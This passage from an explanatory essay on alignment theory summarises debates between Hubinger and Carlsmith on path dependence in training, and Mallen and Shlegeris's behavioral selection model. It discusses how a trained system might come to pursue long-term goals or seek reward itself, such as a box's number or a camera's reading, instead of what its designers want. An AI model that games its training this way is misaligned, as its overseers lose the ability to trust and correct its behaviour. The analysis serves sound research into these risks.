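These comparisons assume that training ends at the solution its biases favour, whatever happens along the way. Hubinger calls this *low path dependence*. Under *high path dependence*, the result depends on what the network learns first and which changes are easy to make next. His evidence for high path dependence is that copies of the language model BERT generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. His evidence for low path dependence is grokking, along with the finding by Mingard and colleagues that gradient descent resembles random sampling. He leans slightly towards low path dependence, while Carlsmith guesses that the path matters.

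Carlsmith points out that the BERT result may show only that the random starting weights matter. Gradient descent could behave like a random draw from the solutions that fit the data, and separate draws would still differ. A separate question is whether building a network step by step puts some solutions out of reach, much as evolution seems to have great difficulty producing wheels.

An inductive bias can make a hypothesis more likely without guaranteeing that training produces it. If training drew at random between the signal hypothesis and the world-state hypothesis, with a bias of 3 to 1 towards the signal hypothesis, one run in four would still end with the world-state hypothesis.

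In Hubinger's account of high path dependence, a system first picks up rough goals, such as going to the right, and learns how its training works before those goals become exact. Training could correct each goal gradually, but he thinks extending the existing goals into the distant future is easier. The system then has a reason to do whatever training rewards, and its score improves immediately.

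Carlsmith asks why this should be the nearest change that brings full reward, since turning the system's goal into reward itself, or into what the designers want, might be just as easy. Suppose the agent watching the box has learned to water crops and then finds out how its reward reaches it. Training could redirect it towards the box's number or the camera's, and either would bring full reward while the view is clear. The result would depend on which change was easier to make from the agent's existing habits, and the easier one need not lead to the shorter hypothesis.

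Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, expect AI systems to have motives that produce behaviour that leads training to select those motives. Seeking reward, pursuing a long-term goal and following a mixture of habits can all meet this condition, so they also give weight to priors, including any preference for simple motives. The two reward hypotheses meet it equally well while the view is clear, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Over a long training run, though, errors in the reward could outweigh that prior.

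*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, acknowledges that this approach leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them. An agent that acts out of habit may never have had to decide between the box and the camera. If it later has to plan in an unfamiliar situation, it might explicitly compare the two explanations of what its reward depends on, as Cohen's ideal agent does. Its choice could then depend on which explanation is simpler in its own concepts, even if gradient descent never favoured either.
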